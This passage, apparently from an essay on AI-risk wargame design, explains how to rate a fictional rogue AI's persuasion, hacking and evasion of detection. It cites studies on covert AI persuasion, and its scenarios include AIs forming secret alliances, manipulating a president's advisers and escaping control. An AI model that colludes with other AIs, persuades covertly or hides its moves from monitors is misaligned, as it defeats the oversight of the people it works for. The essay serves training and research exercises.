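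Whether AI players may talk privately depends on whether they play the same AI. Three people who share the role of Tern represent one mind and should be able to talk whenever they like. If Tern and a Chinese system have separate players, unrestricted private talks would let the two AIs form an alliance without giving anything up or taking any risk. The other players might also see the pair leave the room together and infer something their characters couldn't.

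Written notes carried by the facilitator solve both problems. The facilitator could require the AIs to spend a successful move on opening a channel first, and each note would then carry a risk of interception. If that risk is 1 in 6 per note, three notes would all get through unnoticed 58% of the time. The players would then have a reason to write short notes and trust each other on little evidence, as two real AIs in hiding might have to.

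### Setting a persuasion rating from evidence

Persuasion is the hardest ability to rate, but research on today's AI systems gives a facilitator somewhere to start.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people try to change survey participants' minds about British policies. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. The AIs shifted views by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. Of the participants who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders.

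Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to a scheming assistant. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to use an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up, or the ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

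The two results are compatible. An AI can be very persuasive when someone sits down to hear its case and have almost no effect when it slips arguments into other business. People may also not listen at all. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that only 1.7% of the voters targeted by one American campaign's chatbot replied to it, and that 10% to 20% of those who replied, or two or three in every thousand targeted, stayed engaged for an hour or more.

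A facilitator can use these findings to set a rating that depends on the situation. The chances in this table are one possible reading of the findings, for an AI about as persuasive as those in the studies.

| What Tern tries | Chance on a ten-sided die |
|---|---|
| Win over an opponent in a long written conversation | 5 in 10 |
| The same, if the opponent insists on short, slow messages | 3 in 10 |
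| Slant its everyday advice for one round | 0 in 10 |
| Write to a stranger who has no reason to reply | 0 in 10 |

The second line comes from another test by Hackenburg and colleagues. The AIs normally wrote 294 words per message and answered in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than coached debaters. The human players can therefore defend themselves by making Tern be brief.

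Persuasion should also wear off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If a round covers several months, an official whom Tern wins over could return to their old opinion in the next round unless Tern speaks to them again. Tern then has to use an action every round on each ally, which stops it from keeping the whole cabinet on its side.

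These ratings may be too low for a crisis. The covert chatbot had to wait for one economic policy to come up, whereas a president may ask an AI adviser about the emergency ten times a day. Experimenters must also follow ethical rules that a misaligned AI would ignore. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) describes a covert study on an online debating forum in which accounts run by GPT-4o posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others. The accounts changed more minds than about 98% of the forum's users.

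The ratings may also be too high. A general who disobeys an order risks prison, whereas someone who changes a survey answer risks nothing. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI raised about three times as much for charity as professional canvassers, but Linch points out that each participant was giving away fractions of a pound. Linch weighs the experiments against the small effects seen outside them and puts current AI somewhere between the median person and the median professional in overall persuasive ability.

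Linch's scale continues through the best humans, such as Bill Clinton in a face-to-face political discussion, to abilities beyond any human's. A facilitator can move Tern up the scale as the story advances into the future. The later steps are guesswork, so the organiser should tell players in the debrief how persuasive Tern was and ask what would have changed if Tern had been one step lower.

A successful roll shouldn't determine what another player thinks. If the facilitator tells the president's player that Tern has convinced them, that player loses the decision they came to make. The dice can instead determine how the characters around the president react. The facilitator might say, *Your chief of staff and both of your generals now support Tern's plan*, which puts pressure on the player but leaves the choice with them. Tern's player can still try to persuade the president's player in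 person, without dice.

### Strong at some things, weak at others

An AI doesn't need to be equally good at everything. At The Curve in 2025, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner spoke about "jagged" AI, which becomes superhuman at many tasks while remaining poor at others. One attendee thought this could give people valuable time but doubted the weak areas would stay weak for long. People are uneven too, but they learn from their mistakes and arrange their surroundings to hide their weaknesses.

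In a game, uneven abilities keep the AI beatable without making it dull. Suppose Tern rolls four dice for hacking and one for anything that needs a physical accomplice. A plan to break into a data centre's controls and have somebody carry out a hard drive succeeds 27% of the time, before counting any risk of detection. An AI with two dice for each ability would succeed 31% of the time, despite having fewer dice in total. Tern's player has to find plans that avoid the weak ability or strengthen it, and the humans can win by working out what it is.

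The order in which the AI gains abilities also matters. If Tern becomes very good at hacking before it becomes persuasive, the humans may discover a break-in while they still rely on their own advisers. If persuasion comes first, they may give Tern the passwords. An organiser can run the same scenario in both orders, with the same total number of dice, and get quite different crises. An organiser who lets abilities improve by tier, as in the proposed successor to The Endgame, needn't improve them all at once.

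The humans shouldn't see the full profile. A weakness that everyone knows about is easy to exploit, and real developers would have to find it by testing. But the humans should be able to find at least one weakness, or the uneven profile will only frustrate Tern's player.

### Helping a player who is less clever than the role

Dice can represent an AI's skill at carrying out a plan, but the player still has to think of one. Training is unlikely to close the gap between the player's ability and the AI's. Hackenburg and colleagues gave debaters about eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place. The debaters made more checkable claims in each conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1 percentage point, which could have been chance.

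More planning time is the easiest help to give, and it fits the fiction because an AI can think much faster than its opponents. The organiser can send out Tern's briefing a few days early and let its player plan through the breaks. The player can also use the time to draft long, detailed persuasive messages that nobody could type on the spot. But plans go out of date. One that depends on a friendly head of security is useless if the company dismisses that person in round one.

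A team playing the AI, as in The Treacherous Turn, can adapt its plans during play, but it leaves fewer people for other roles. In a game of 12, a team of three takes a quarter of the players. Teams can also plan badly. In one Wargame Developments game, players on the war-planning committee of an imaginary country had private orders to secure the leading part for their own service. They hid useful information from each other, and by the end they wanted agreement so much that they ignored fatal defects in the plan. An AI team should therefore share a single goal, and one member should argue against each plan before the team submits it.

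A reader of the Endgame proposal suggested using an online crowd, which would have more ideas than any team but could easily leak them. If each of 200 viewers has a 1% chance of telling somebody in the room, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. The organiser could avoid this by consulting the crowd a week before the game. The organiser would tell viewers Tern's abilities and access, but not the date or the players' names, and ask them to suggest plans. Tern's player would then arrive with a dozen good ideas, though too many would overload them, as happened to players in Intelligence Rising.

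The facilitator can also give hints to represent the foresight of a very capable AI. For example, a warning that the engineer would probably report an attempted bribe may save the player from a plan that Tern would never have tried. But a facilitator who knows everyone's secrets may end up playing Tern for the player. Hints should therefore use only information that Tern could have, and the player should have to ask for them.

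In a simple version of this, the player names three plans and hears each one's chance of success before choosing. If the chances are 33%, 56% and 80%, a player who picks blindly will succeed about 56% of the time, while one who knows the odds can choose the 80% plan. In the dice model, knowing the odds helps as much as going from two dice to four, and the idea still comes from the player. The facilitator shouldn't reveal the chance of detection if Tern wouldn't know how closely the humans are watching.

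Better odds are the quickest remedy, because the facilitator only has to add a die. They help a player with reasonable plans and bad luck, but they do nothing for one who can't think of a move. They can also make the other players doubt the result. NATO Allied Command Transformation insists that players must trust the adjudication and find its results believable. An AI that succeeds with a silly plan because it is "superintelligent" will lose that trust quickly. The facilitator can often keep it by describing a better version of the plan: *Tern didn't email the guard. It found out that the guard's shift was ending and waited.*

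Free judgement by an umpire is riskier for an AI player than for most others. Nineteenth-century Prussian officers first played their wargame, Kriegsspiel, under complex written rules, then found these too slow and let the umpire decide. Wargame Developments considers this more realistic, because an umpire can take account of everything in a particular situation. But an umpire's judgement depends on how well the player explains the move. A cyber-security expert playing Tern will describe a more convincing attack than a novice with the same briefing. Fixed ratings protect the novice, so an organiser who can't recruit an expert should rely more on those ratings.

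No known study compares these remedies. For a game with one AI player, early briefing and stated odds seem the best place to start, since they need no extra people and leave the decisions to the player. Some players will hold back because they fear others will judge their decisions wrong. NATO Allied Command Transformation has seen participants refuse to make any decision because of this fear, and someone playing a superintelligence has more reason than most to worry about looking foolish. It helps to tell the whole group at the start that Tern's player is allowed to fail.

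### When the AI should win

Some exercises are uneven by design. NATO Allied Command Transformation accepts that an exercise may restrict the opposing force to suit its purpose. An organiser may also leave the AI stronger than everyone else, as the Endgame proposal does in its late stages.

An unbeatable AI makes sense if the lesson is that people have to act early, and if they could have saved themselves by doing so. Players who lose in round five because they ignored a warning in round two will probably remember the lesson. If the AI would have won anyway, they may learn instead that nothing they do helps.

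The organiser can check the balance by estimating how often the AI wins against careless players and against careful ones. In the dice model, suppose a company that neglects monitoring has a 1 in 20 chance of detecting each move, while one that invests heavily has a 1 in 3 chance. An AI with two dice beats the careless company 76% of the time and the careful one 15% of the time. Most unprepared groups will lose, but their decisions still matter a great deal. If the figures were 95% and 90%, the players' decisions would make little difference.

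An AI that nobody can stop is least useful in an exercise meant to test or practise responses. If officials lose no matter what they do, they get no feedback on whether isolating the network was better than negotiating. Researchers can't compare defences either, because all of them appear equally worthless. If the scenario requires certain defeat, the organiser can score something other than victory, such as how many months the humans held out or how many people they evacuated.

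Some organisers only want to show a sceptical audience what losing to a superior AI could look like. That is a legitimate demonstration, but an hour is enough for it, and the organiser should say afterwards that the rules determined the ending.

A helpless AI can do more harm than an unbeatable one, because fewer people will complain about it. Officials who shut down a rogue system in 20 minutes will be pleased, and their managers may take the result as proof that the emergency plan works. After an easy win, the facilitator should ask Tern's player which move they most wanted to make and what prevented it. If a security measure prevented it, the humans earned their win. If the player ran out of actions or couldn't think of anything, the exercise hasn't seriously tested the plan.
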